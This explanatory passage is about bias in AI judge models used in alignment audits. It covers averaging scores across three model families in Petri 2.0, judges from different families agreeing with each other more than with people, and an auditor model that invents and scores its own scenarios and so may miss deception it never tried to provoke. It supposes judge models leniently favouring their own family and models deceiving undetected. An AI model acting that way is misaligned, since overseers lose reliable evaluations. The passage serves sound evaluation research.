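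Adding judges from other model families can reduce the effect of this bias. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.6 with other companies' models in Petri 2.0, models from three different providers scored each conversation, and Anthropic reported the average. Sonnet 4.6 still scored better on the five main measures than any other provider's model available through an API. This is stronger evidence than a Claude judge alone could provide, because one judge's favoritism has a third of the effect when three scores are averaged. If the Claude judge scored Claude models 0.6 points too leniently, the average would shift by 0.2 points.

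If each judge favored its own family equally, averaging the judges' scores would give models from the three providers the same advantage, but a model from a fourth provider would get none. Averaging can also hide a useful disagreement. Scores of 2, 2 and 5 have the same average as three scores of 3, but the 5 may come from the only judge that noticed a problem. Developers would learn more from seeing the three scores separately, especially if the judge from the target model's own family is consistently the most lenient.

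Judges from different families can also agree with one another more than with people, as they did in PRIMEAPE. They may all rate cautious, well-organized answers highly, since their developers train them for similar purposes.

A new judge would still be scoring conversations produced by the same auditor. In the ten-failure study, Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and scored them, so a kind of deception that it did not try to provoke would not appear in any conversation. Other companies' models could cheaply score the saved conversations to test the judge's verdicts. But a model from another family, or a person, would have to conduct some of the audits to find failures that a Claude auditor overlooks.
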